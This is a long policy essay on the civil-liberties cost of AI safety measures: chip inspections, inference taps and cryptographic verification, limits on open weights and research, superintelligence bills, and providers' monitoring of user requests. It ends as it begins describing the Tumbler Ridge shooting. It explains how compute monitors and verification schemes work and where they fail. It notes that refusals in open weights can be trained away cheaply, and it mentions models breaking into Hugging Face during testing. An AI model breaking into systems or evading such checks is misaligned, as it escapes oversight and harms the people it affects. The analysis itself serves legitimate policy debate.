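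Inspectors can detect forbidden work by checking a small random sample of a data centre's output. If 0.1 per cent of the output comes from forbidden work and inspectors check 5,000 pieces, their chance of finding at least one forbidden piece is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99 per cent. For a data centre that answers a billion requests a day, 5,000 pieces would be one in every 200,000 of that day's answers.

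The plan also uses monitoring to detect forbidden research. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's defenders writes that a secret project would find it very hard to use the legal AIs for its research, because "inference monitoring" would reveal it. A machine can match an answer to an approved model without understanding what the user wanted, but somebody or something has to examine the content to notice forbidden research. The two uses therefore affect privacy very differently, and much of the dispute over Plan A comes from failing to distinguish them.

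AI researchers would lose far more privacy than anyone else. Plan A calls for total research transparency, which Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, summarises as everyone being able to see whatever any AI researcher can see. That includes training code, designs for new models and the results of experiments. AI companies would lose most of their trade secrets, but the public could check what the companies and their regulators were doing.

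Laptops and phones stay outside the scheme at first. According to Alexander, the plan estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could arrange in secret. If an AI-driven boom pushed production of consumer hardware towards twice its current level, governments might cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or have consumer chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. At present growth rates, production would reach that point in the mid-2030s. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but the redesigned chips would take away some of every computer buyer's freedom to run what they like.

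### A stricter treaty and a set of export rules

Like Plan A, a draft international agreement from November 2025 tries to postpone superintelligence, but it would stop large-scale training rather than slow it down. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside estimates suggest was used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need official oversight. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

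The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. At 40 per cent of their top speed, which is typical for training, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. At $40,000 each they cost $640,000, so the rule would apply to some university departments and small companies but to almost no households. The drafters accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think the danger of a race is worse.

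The draft would restrict companies more than Plan A, but it could intrude less on privacy. If large training runs are illegal, inspectors only have to confirm that none is taking place. Under Plan A, inspectors would eventually have to judge what kind of training a company was doing, and governments would negotiate over which methods to allow.

The United States already has some chip rules. Alexander describes rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers must verify their customers' identities, much as a bank would, and show that those customers verify theirs. They must certify how well the buyers guard the chips, and confirm that the buyers have promised not to disclose the parameters of models trained on the chips without informing the US government. An independent laboratory must confirm that the chips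 are no more powerful than the maker has reported.

Alexander argues that Plan A's critics said nothing about these rules, some of which are stricter than anything the plan asks of chipmakers. The comparison works for identity checks and physical security, which evidently do not turn a country into a police state. It is less useful for the rest of the plan, because the January rules concern exports and do not let inspectors tap a data centre's cables or give a foreign government a switch to turn the centre off.

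Older American rules also put conditions on foreign data centres. To receive chips under an approved-buyer scheme run by BIS, the US export control agency, an operator must meet physical, cyber and personnel security standards and have no ties to certain military or intelligence bodies. It must also have a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so. A regulator could use a condition like that to refuse chips to an operator that helped a government spy on its citizens.

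Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia will verify where its chips are when cloud firms outside the United States use them, though the company has given no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to show which country a chip is in but not which building, and the check doesn't show what anyone is doing with the chip.

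### The dispute over surveillance

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that Plan A would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost everything people do with AI, because the optical taps would give monitors inference as plain text. Plan A also predicts that most of the economy will run on inference, so that text would include a firm's strategy, an engineer's designs and a politician's campaign. The critique compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on a person's computer. Since the plan also bans new open-weight models, people could not avoid the monitoring by running an advanced model at home.

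Plan A promises zero data retention for some consumers, but according to the critique it limits how much of the world's compute may run under that promise. The next table gives the caps the critique reports, each cap's share of their combined total, and the number of people per H100-equivalent, assuming a world population of eight billion.

| Privacy promise | Cap (H100-equivalents) | Share of total | People per H100-equivalent |
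|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% | 80,000 |
| A probabilistic version | 100 million | 0.1% | 80 |
| None | 100 billion | 99.9% | 0.08 |

The plan might protect a larger share of conversations than these shares of compute suggest, because most of the unprotected compute would presumably go to AI systems working for companies, which use far more of it than someone asking about a rash. The price of a given amount of AI output has also been falling by about 98 per cent a year, by Alexander's figures, so 100,000 H100-equivalents might one day serve many simple conversations. But the critic adds that only comparatively weak models could run with full protection. Someone preparing a defence against a criminal charge would want the best model available, and would have to use one that the government could monitor.

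The critic's other complaint is that the plan has elaborate deterrents to stop either country from leaving the deal, but none to stop a country from dropping zero data retention. A government could keep every safety measure and quietly abandon the privacy rules, and the critic concludes that the plan offers only a hope that this won't happen.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, such as an all-out race or a campaign to sabotage China's AI projects. Under Plan A, more companies in more countries would have frontier AI, and the public could see how they trained it, which would make abuse harder. He thought only a complete shutdown could plausibly be less frightening in this respect. He added that any government might turn authoritarian, so that possibility counts against the other plans too.

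Kokotajlo then conceded that the plan would still work "OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with far more inference under zero data retention. If so, the most intrusive parts of Plan A are optional, and a better version would drop them. His concession is hard to reconcile fully with the claim that inference monitoring would help to expose secret projects, because nobody can search conversations that the provider has not kept. With more privacy for users, the plan would probably rely more on the other obstacles to a secret project, chiefly its shortage of chips.

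Alexander thinks the talk of dystopia is hyperbole and compares the chip rules with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories that make these drugs register and submit to inspections. So do pharmacies, which also have to guard their stock and enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Doctors and patients find the system very annoying, and it sometimes causes shortages, but Xanax remains cheap and few people would call the result a panopticon. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. (A chip expert he consulted guessed 20th to 95th.)

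This responds well to objections to registering chips but poorly to the critique, which is mostly about the taps. A pharmacy's records show who bought a sedative, which is already sensitive, but an AI provider's records may show why the person cannot sleep. Alexander also cites zero data retention as a reason to prefer Plan A to the present, in which companies already scan chats. Zero data retention would benefit the people it covered, but if the reported caps are right, it would not cover anyone who needed a powerful model.

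The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, wrote that the plan's main restrictions "violate at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments". The First Amendment to the US constitution protects speech, and the Fourth protects people against unreasonable searches. Naam called the plan a recipe for authoritarianism, despite its good intentions.

American courts would probably allow inspections of data centres more readily than searches of private conversations. They have long let inspectors enter closely regulated businesses without a warrant under certain conditions, and a data centre full of licensed chips might well become such a business. The courts used to give little protection to information that people had handed to a company, but in 2018 the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain long-term location records from a mobile phone company.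 A year of someone's questions to a chatbot can reveal more than their movements do. The First Amendment is more relevant to the ban on publishing new models, but it might also protect people who would stop asking certain questions if they knew that officials could read them.

Mowshowitz replied that equating limits on compute with the worst governments of the twentieth century was hyperbolic, that Naam was comparing Plan A with an unrealistic world in which AI races ahead and nothing goes badly wrong, and that Naam had offered no alternative that would work if superintelligence were close. The reply did not address the law. Mowshowitz accepts that the plan has real drawbacks and does not endorse it as written, but believes that any solution will require people to give up some things they hold sacred, because staying alive is one of them.

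Naam would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and a plausible antisocial will in the machines. He already favours independent audits, so the two disagree mainly about how large and how near the danger is. Buterin, who is unsure which of them is right, suggested that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep the agreement, because people have crossed so many red lines almost without noticing.

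Under the proportionality test, Mowshowitz's answer addresses whether the plan's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Even if the danger is large, a government would also have to show that no less intrusive plan would work. That depends on whether inspectors can check a data centre without reading the data in it.

### Why chips are not like uranium

Supporters of chip controls often point to nuclear inspections, which have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without inspectors reading private correspondence. Throughout the 2020s, opponents answered that chips are very different from uranium. Uranium has few uses, and inspectors can tell them apart by measuring how enriched it is, without knowing what a power station's electricity is used for. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a weapon generally needs about 90 per cent.

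An AI chip looks the same whether it is translating a novel, modelling a protein or training a dangerous system, so an inspector standing beside it would learn almost nothing about its use. Opponents of chip controls concluded that a government could police the use of chips only by looking at the calculations themselves. They argued that controls on chips would inevitably turn into surveillance of people, because these calculations contain company secrets and private conversations.

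The first half of this argument is correct, and it explains why current rules are so weak. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe that many regulations now use training compute to decide which models need special scrutiny, but regulators must rely on developers' figures because they have no technical way to check them. The second half assumes that checking a calculation requires seeing its contents, but cryptographers have worked for decades on ways to avoid this. As Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes it, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other receives the result and evidence that the right program and data were used, but never sees the data.

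### Checking the work without reading it

Secure hardware is the most mature approach. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, explains two features that Nvidia's H100 chips already have. Attestation lets a chip prove that it is, for example, a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. Confidential computing creates a sealed area inside the chip and proves to outsiders which code is running there, while keeping the data private.

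However, researchers keep finding flaws in such sealed areas, and the proof is only as trustworthy as the chip's manufacturer. A Chinese inspector, for example, might not want to rely on Nvidia's honesty. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes building new mechanisms into AI chips that could prove claims about how people use them, and even enforce some rules, without exposing private data. But new chips take years to replace old ones, so this would not help much with an agreement that had to start soon.

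Another design works with the chips that data centres already have. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how it would protect the contents of the cables:

1. A tap records the traffic, and the system turns each record into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the record would change the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
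2. The inspector receives only the signed hashes. The operator keeps the original records.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching originals into a secure computer. If the operator altered them, the hashes will no longer match.
4. The secure computer checks the records and tells the inspector the outcome in a format that both sides agreed beforehand, such as a simple pass or fail.

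*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a paper on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same approach and would keep the secure computer disconnected from all networks. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 per cent to the upfront cost of the site, and that tapping the much faster links inside would add about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. The check also requires that a model give exactly the same answer when someone repeats the calculation, which AI systems often don't do by default. The AI company Thinking Machines estimates that fixing this reduces performance by about 5 per cent.

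This is much better than a tap that delivers plain text to a government. It still conflicts with zero data retention, because the operator has to store the originals until the inspector can no longer ask for them. During that time, a court could order the operator to hand them over, or a thief could steal them. Giving the inspector a short deadline to request them would reduce these risks but not remove them.

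Zero-knowledge proofs could make it unnecessary to open the records at all. They are a form of cryptography that lets someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else, so an operator could prove that an answer came from an approved model without showing anyone the question, the answer or the model. But in experiments with very small models, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation.

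Sampling helps here too. If proving a piece of output took a million times as much compute as producing it, an operator that set aside 0.1 per cent of its compute for proofs could prove one in every billion pieces. But each proof may also have to cover all the earlier text in a conversation, which could require another 10,000 times more compute. The operator could then prove only one piece in ten trillion, so small violations would easily go undetected. Recent analyses consider zero-knowledge proofs promising but impractical at frontier scale, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who dispute that verdict.

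Purely physical limits reveal the least about what people use the chips for. Chips that train a model together exchange vast amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send and receive text. A slow connection therefore greatly hampers training but barely affects chat, and nobody has to inspect the data passing through it. Regularly wiping the chips' memory would also hinder training, which depends on changes that build up over time. Neither method is ready. Nobody has measured how much slow connections would hold back training at the largest scale, and services that generate video need faster ones. In an early test, wiping one rack of chips took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched.

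| Method | What it can establish | What it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | The chip's location | Announced by Nvidia, no start date |
| Secure hardware | That a chip is genuine and which code it runs | The identity of the code | On the market, with recurring flaws |
| Taps with hashes | That a random sample of output came from an approved model | An agreed result, though the operator must keep records | Designs, with some parts available |
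| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a calculation followed agreed rules | Almost nothing else | Too slow for routine use on frontier models |
| Slow links and memory wipes | That large-scale training would be difficult | Nothing about content | Early tests |

The opponents' conclusion therefore looks too strong. Inspectors could probably learn whether a data centre is training a new model without reading anyone's conversations, so a government that insisted on plain text for this purpose would struggle to show that it had chosen the least intrusive means. The uranium argument still has force when the aim is to detect misuse, because inspectors can't use any of these methods to find out whether a permitted model is helping someone to do harm unless a program examines the content and reports what it finds.

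The methods are also not ready for a treaty. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could run again. Satellite images of idle buildings don't reveal anyone's messages, so an early treaty might intrude little on people's privacy, but it would take away the AI services they use and much of the value of the companies that provide them. Alexander expects the technology in Plan A to need another one or two years of work. A government in a hurry might prefer plain-text taps, which are simpler, and promise to replace them later.

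### How long large sites will be enough

Chip controls affect few people only as long as dangerous AI needs a great many chips. Alexander notes that chips and algorithms improve every year, so a system that needs a city-sized data centre to train today may one day need only the equipment of a university department. Neither country could then be sure that the other was keeping the deal, since anyone might have a few suitable machines. To stop such progress completely, governments might need measures that Alexander calls "authoritarian-seeming". Plan A would slow it down and try to solve the main safety problems before dangerous AI could be trained on so little equipment.

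A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* thought this far too optimistic. The commenter argued that researchers who are free to talk to one another will probably discover and publish a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, whatever governments do about giant data centres. Another reader replied that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If so, limits on chips would slow that progress too. The first commenter wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish and to whom they may teach it. Kokotajlo was open to stronger measures if the political will appeared, but warned that limits on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe.

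## Restricting the release of models and research

Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but they don't stop finished models or published ideas from spreading. The mildest way to limit that spread is staged access, in which a developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets a few customers use it before the public can. A ban on publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) is more severe because nobody outside the company gets a copy. The most severe restriction limits what researchers may study or tell one another.

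### Staged access to a hosted model

A developer that hosts its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the worrying ones. It can also close a customer's account, fix a weakness that somebody has found, or withdraw the model. Staged access, in which some users get the model before others, gives defenders time to prepare. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, the organisations that maintain important software can use it to repair those flaws before attackers get the same help.

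In 2026, Anthropic voluntarily withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Amodei regards the model as the clearest sign that frontier AI could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. The US government then began to take part in such release decisions. Leicht writes in *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, that the government stopped Anthropic from admitting more partners and told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models temporarily.

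The government went further with Claude Fable 5, a model that Leicht calls relatively harmless. Officials who felt left out of the decision to release it imposed export controls so sweeping that the model came off the market. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander says the official concern was hacking and terrorism, and that the government let Fable return only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. Leicht adds that this took several rounds of negotiation, in which Anthropic had to show what its classifiers could and could not do.

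Staged access restricts each person only slightly, and enforcing it requires no searches. It hurts customers who have to wait, small companies whose larger rivals are already using the better model, and independent researchers who cannot examine it. It also gives whoever has access an advantage over everyone else. But it reduces the danger of a sudden wave of attacks before defenders have had a chance to prepare. This benefit is temporary, since Alexander expects open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months if trends hold.

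A short delay for a model that can break into critical systems should pass the proportionality test fairly easily. The procedure in the Fable case is much harder to defend. Quartz (2026) reports that, under President Trump's executive order, developers give the government access to models before release only voluntarily. Leicht explains how a voluntary arrangement can become a licence. The government sees each model first and has four weeks to respond, and officials who dislike a model can prolong the tests without ever refusing its release. After what happened to Fable, no sensible developer will release a frontier model without asking the government. The White House also declined to publish its framework for these decisions, so companies had to guess at the rules.

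If the government holds up a model without formally refusing its release, the company has no decision to appeal. Published criteria, a firm deadline and a right to go to court would give the government the same power to delay a dangerous model, with much less harm to due process. Leicht, who thinks more state control is inevitable, wants Congress to pass a law soon and independent evaluators to do much of the testing, so that intelligence agencies are not the only ones who know enough to decide.

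### Why safeguards do not survive publication

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on a machine the developer does not control, where the developer's classifiers, account closures and later fixes no longer apply. The model's own refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove them using a tiny fraction of the compute that went into the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that nobody can recall a model after its release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* reports that thousands of variants without safeguards already circulate freely.

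The government allowed Fable back on the market because of its classifiers. That argument would not work for an equally capable open-weight model, because a person with a private copy can run it without the classifiers.

The same lack of control makes open weights valuable to people who care about civil liberties. Nobody else can read what someone asks a model on their own computer, and no company or government can cut them off from it. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published also defends open weights on safety grounds. It argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that many outside teams can find flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

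Amodei disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The letter's argument is stronger for software than for biology. A programmer can fix a flaw within hours of finding it and send the fix to millions of machines, while a laboratory that learns of a new pathogen still has to develop a vaccine and persuade people to take it.

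### Whether to ban open weights

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, which complicates any American ban. In July 2026, reports suggested that some US officials were considering forbidding American companies from using them. Many technology companies signed the open letter in response. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes agreement between two companies that often differ on AI policy. Anthropic, which some people had accused of wanting a ban to protect its business, said that it had never asked for one and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Brookings, a Washington think tank, warned that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

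An American ban would also not work very well. Alexander thinks stopping local companies from serving Chinese models would achieve little, whereas a Chinese ban on producing them would be effective. Attackers could still download the models from abroad, while law-abiding American companies would lose them. To stop private use as well, the police would have to find out what people keep on their own computers, which is far more intrusive than telling a few developers what they may publish.

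Companies may stop releasing open-weight models even without a ban. Alexander notes that the most recent open models cost more than $100 million to train, and doubts that companies would give away one that cost $10 billion. But a government that wants to prevent AI-assisted pandemics cannot rely on high training costs to prevent dangerous releases, because less expensive models can also be dangerous.

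A narrower rule would ban the publication only of models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with a biological weapon. Developers would have to run the test with the safeguards removed, since users can remove them. Leicht would also like researchers to find ways to separate dangerous abilities from general ability, so that nobody can easily train the dangerous ones back in. If they succeeded, a developer could publish a model that helps with chemistry homework but is poor at making weapons, and a ban on all new open models would fail the third step of the proportionality test. Even if they didn't, the narrower rule would still let developers publish harmless models, and it seems justified for the gravest biological risks, provided that China applies a similar rule.

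### Plan A's substitute for open weights

*AI 2040* proposes a much broader ban. Under Plan A, the United States and China would stop companies from training open-weight models after 2030. The governments would not search for older ones, and Alexander points out that nobody would check private computers, because the ban would work by stopping large companies from making the models. He still considers the ban a loss of freedom.

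Instead, the plan relies on total research transparency. A company could keep its weights private, but anyone with as much compute could train a comparable model from its published algorithms. The group predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. A government that wanted to censor AI would then have to deal with several companies outside its borders.

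*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains why Plan A prefers publishing algorithms to publishing weights. A criminal needs little compute to remove the refusals from a model whose weights are public, but a great deal to train a model from published code. The paper also argues that code and training data reveal more about a model than its weights do, because nobody can yet interpret the weights. If a company had secretly trained its model to favour the company or a government, outsiders could find the evidence in the training process.

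A commenter disagreed about the audits and would choose the weights, because many techniques for detecting misbehaviour inside a model need only those. One of the plan's authors conceded in reply that most of the training data would stay secret, so auditors would have the code but could not fully check the data. Krier, who works for an AI company, objected that forced publication weakens property rights and removes the incentive to discover better algorithms. The plan is meant to weaken that incentive, because nobody can take back an algorithm once it is known.

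For an individual, published algorithms are a poor replacement for open-weight models. Someone with a good computer can run an open-weight model in private, but needs a data centre to use a training recipe. Publishing algorithms therefore protects people against a monopoly on AI much better than it protects their privacy.

Alexander worries most that a less idealistic government would pass the ban without the duty to publish algorithms. That would remove the models the government could not censor and replace them with nothing. He also doubts that foreign competitors would help much, because companies abroad generally comply when the United States tells them to block American users. People could get around such blocks with software that disguises their location, though only the technically skilled would bother. He adds that these are the same people who use open-weight models today, so the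 loss might be smaller than it looks.

A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* thinks every plan of this kind has the problem, because governments carrying out a plan that avoids concentrating power would always have reason to switch to a similar one that concentrates it. A legislature could make the ban lapse whenever the publication duty was not in force, but a later legislature could remove that condition. Kokotajlo has conceded that Plan A could work without the ban, so a government would struggle to show that the ban is necessary.

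### Code, weights and the First Amendment

American law protects some of these things much better than others. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour. It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the licensing rule restricted speech. The ruling is famous but has limited authority, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any new decision. The panel also said it was not extending protection to all software.

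Other appeals courts have agreed that code can be speech but let governments regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The order restricted expression, but it targeted the program's function, so the judges applied a less demanding test than they would have for a ban on an opinion.

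The licence requirement in Bernstein's case was a prior restraint, a rule or order that stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, but one judge made an exception in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its reporter had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The judge blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only restrict the press. About six months later, the government dropped the case because others had published similar information. The article then appeared, and no appeals court ruled on the order.

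How these cases apply to model weights is unsettled. A company could argue that weights are a scientific result that researchers download to study and build on. The government could answer that weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read, including the people who produced them, and that most people download them to run the model. The government's argument seems somewhat stronger, because the panel in *Bernstein* relied on the fact that people read source code. A court that accepted this argument would probably still ask whether a ban on releasing weights restricted more than it needed to. A ban limited to models that had failed a danger test would be easier to defend on that point than a ban on all open weights.

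Research papers and training code are much closer to what Bernstein wanted to publish. Plan A would therefore restrict the material with the weakest claim to protection and leave the best-protected material free. Its requirement that companies publish also has legal problems, because they could argue that it takes their trade secrets without compensation and forces them to speak.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

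In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill, not yet law, that would restrict building models as well as releasing them. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and have that agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolution.

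The definition of superintelligence is unusually broad. It covers any system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

In November, Del Schlangen objected in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill would outlaw models that people already use. The bill would also ban any system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models can do both. Schlangen also pointed out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

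Supporters could reply that a ban that waited for superintelligence would come too late, so the law has to apply to earlier signs. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act before another warning shot, and July's intrusion into Hugging Face makes this a reasonable concern. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also presents the bill as a check on powerful companies in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and a pause on a few dozen developers would not affect most people's liberties. But according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, those people would miss out on the faster medical research and lower cost of living it expects from more capable AI.

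The bill's breadth is harder to defend than its purpose. According to Schlangen, it bans possessing or funding a system with a precursor trait, as well as developing or deploying one. Someone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model might then be committing a crime by keeping it, and the authorities could enforce that rule only by searching private machines. American courts also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to follow, and few people could say with confidence which traits "could lead to" superintelligence. A version that applied only to large developers, used published tests and left private copies alone would provide most of the same protection against loss of control. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design better AI systems. The present bill uses that term once and never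 defines it, so a narrower bill would need to define it carefully.

### A power to block risky training

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept outside evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and likely to help authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

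In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed giving government a narrower power, to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Extending the power to training makes sense if the danger is loss of control, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. For example, OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face.

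Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the waiting period to itself, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, covers a delay in the company's training. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic, and rivals have reason to be wary of rules that a competitor helped to write.

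Of the proposals before Congress and the public, this one probably restricts civil liberties least. It applies to a few very large companies, it leaves users and academic authors alone, and a training run is an industrial activity that communicates nothing to anyone until the company releases the result. Its weak point is evidence, because a regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet and could justify almost any refusal by predicting a terrible outcome. A fixed waiting period avoids much of this problem because it applies to everyone and ends on a known date. An indefinite block should require specific evidence from tests of earlier models and a prompt court hearing.

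### Limits on research

The agreement drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict research as well as the size of training runs. They argue that better algorithms would let people build more capable systems without exceeding the size limit. They would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. They want these prohibitions to be as narrow as possible, and cite experience with nuclear and chemical weapons, but they think the rules might have to be extended to other approaches to AI.

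The commenter on *AI 2040* who wants to limit what AI researchers may publish and teach would ideally also make it illegal to pay them. The commenter would exempt a few theorists, whose work needs almost no compute. No other restriction on release addresses the danger that someone will discover how to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

The restrictions would burden academics, students and hobbyists who have never trained a large model, and everyone who relies on them for independent advice about whether AI is safe. The rules would be hard to keep narrow, because a method that trains a model with half the data could help a hospital read scans and also help a company build superintelligence. Since researchers can exchange such ideas in a seminar or a private message, a government serious about the ban would have to monitor scientists' conversations. Scher and colleagues admit that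 their proposed agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more.

Krier makes a different objection, that people learn how AI systems work by building them. If development had stopped at GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, researchers would understand far less about AI than they do now. Plan A accepts this point and proposes continuing to train stronger models up to the limit of what people can control.

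A government can avoid much of the conflict by regulating experiments instead of ideas. It can forbid laboratories from making a virus more contagious without forbidding virologists from discussing how viruses spread. Similarly, it could forbid companies from letting an AI system redesign its successor without supervision, and inspectors could enforce the rule at large data centres. Such a rule has a reasonable chance of passing the proportionality test, but a general ban on publishing research into better algorithms does not, because it would silence thousands of people to stop a few discoveries that nobody can identify in advance.

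A court might still block publication of a single, specific result, such as a short recipe that let anyone with a few chips build a system capable of escaping control. A judge blocked publication in the *Progressive* case, but the order lasted only until other people published much the same information. An order against an AI paper would likewise gain time only if no other researcher was close to the same discovery, and the government would have to convince a judge of the danger without revealing the recipe.

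## Monitoring what people ask AI systems

Rules on chips, models and research do little to stop someone who uses a permitted model to plan an attack. The company that hosts the model may be the only one able to notice, because the plan passes through its servers as text. The largest providers therefore search their customers' requests for signs of misuse.

### From a request to a police report

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to make a virus spread more easily. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests, and separate software examines the exchange. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with the fingerprints of known material. Most people whose requests trigger a safeguard probably see only a refusal.

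If the software flags the account, a trained employee reads the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier activity. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, send it for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules. For a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal only to OpenAI.

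A few cases receive deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. When the police contact OpenAI first, its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2025) allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Google's general policy has a similar exception for emergencies.

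How long a conversation is kept depends on the provider and on whether it was flagged. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, so the score from a false alarm can remain for years after the chat is deleted. OpenAI normally keeps developers' requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Under its 2025 policies, Google kept developers' requests for 55 days for the same purpose, and kept chats from the consumer Gemini app for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

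### Identity checks for sensitive abilities

A request to find weaknesses in software looks the same whether it comes from the company that maintains the software or from an attacker. Providers have begun to tell these users apart by checking who they are. In February 2026 OpenAI opened a programme that gives verified security workers fuller access to its models' cyber abilities, and Anthropic opened a similar one in April. OpenAI has also let vetted life science institutions use models with fewer restrictions on biology.

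These checks are a know-your-customer rule for a few dangerous abilities, and people who use AI for anything else don't have to prove who they are. Applicants give up some privacy, and students and independent researchers are at a disadvantage because they have no employer to vouch for them. The checks are also a better test of competence than of intentions. The scientists whom Anthropic blocked over possible weapons work might well have passed a credentials check, so a provider still has some reason to monitor the people it has verified.

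### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, wounded about two dozen other people and shot herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

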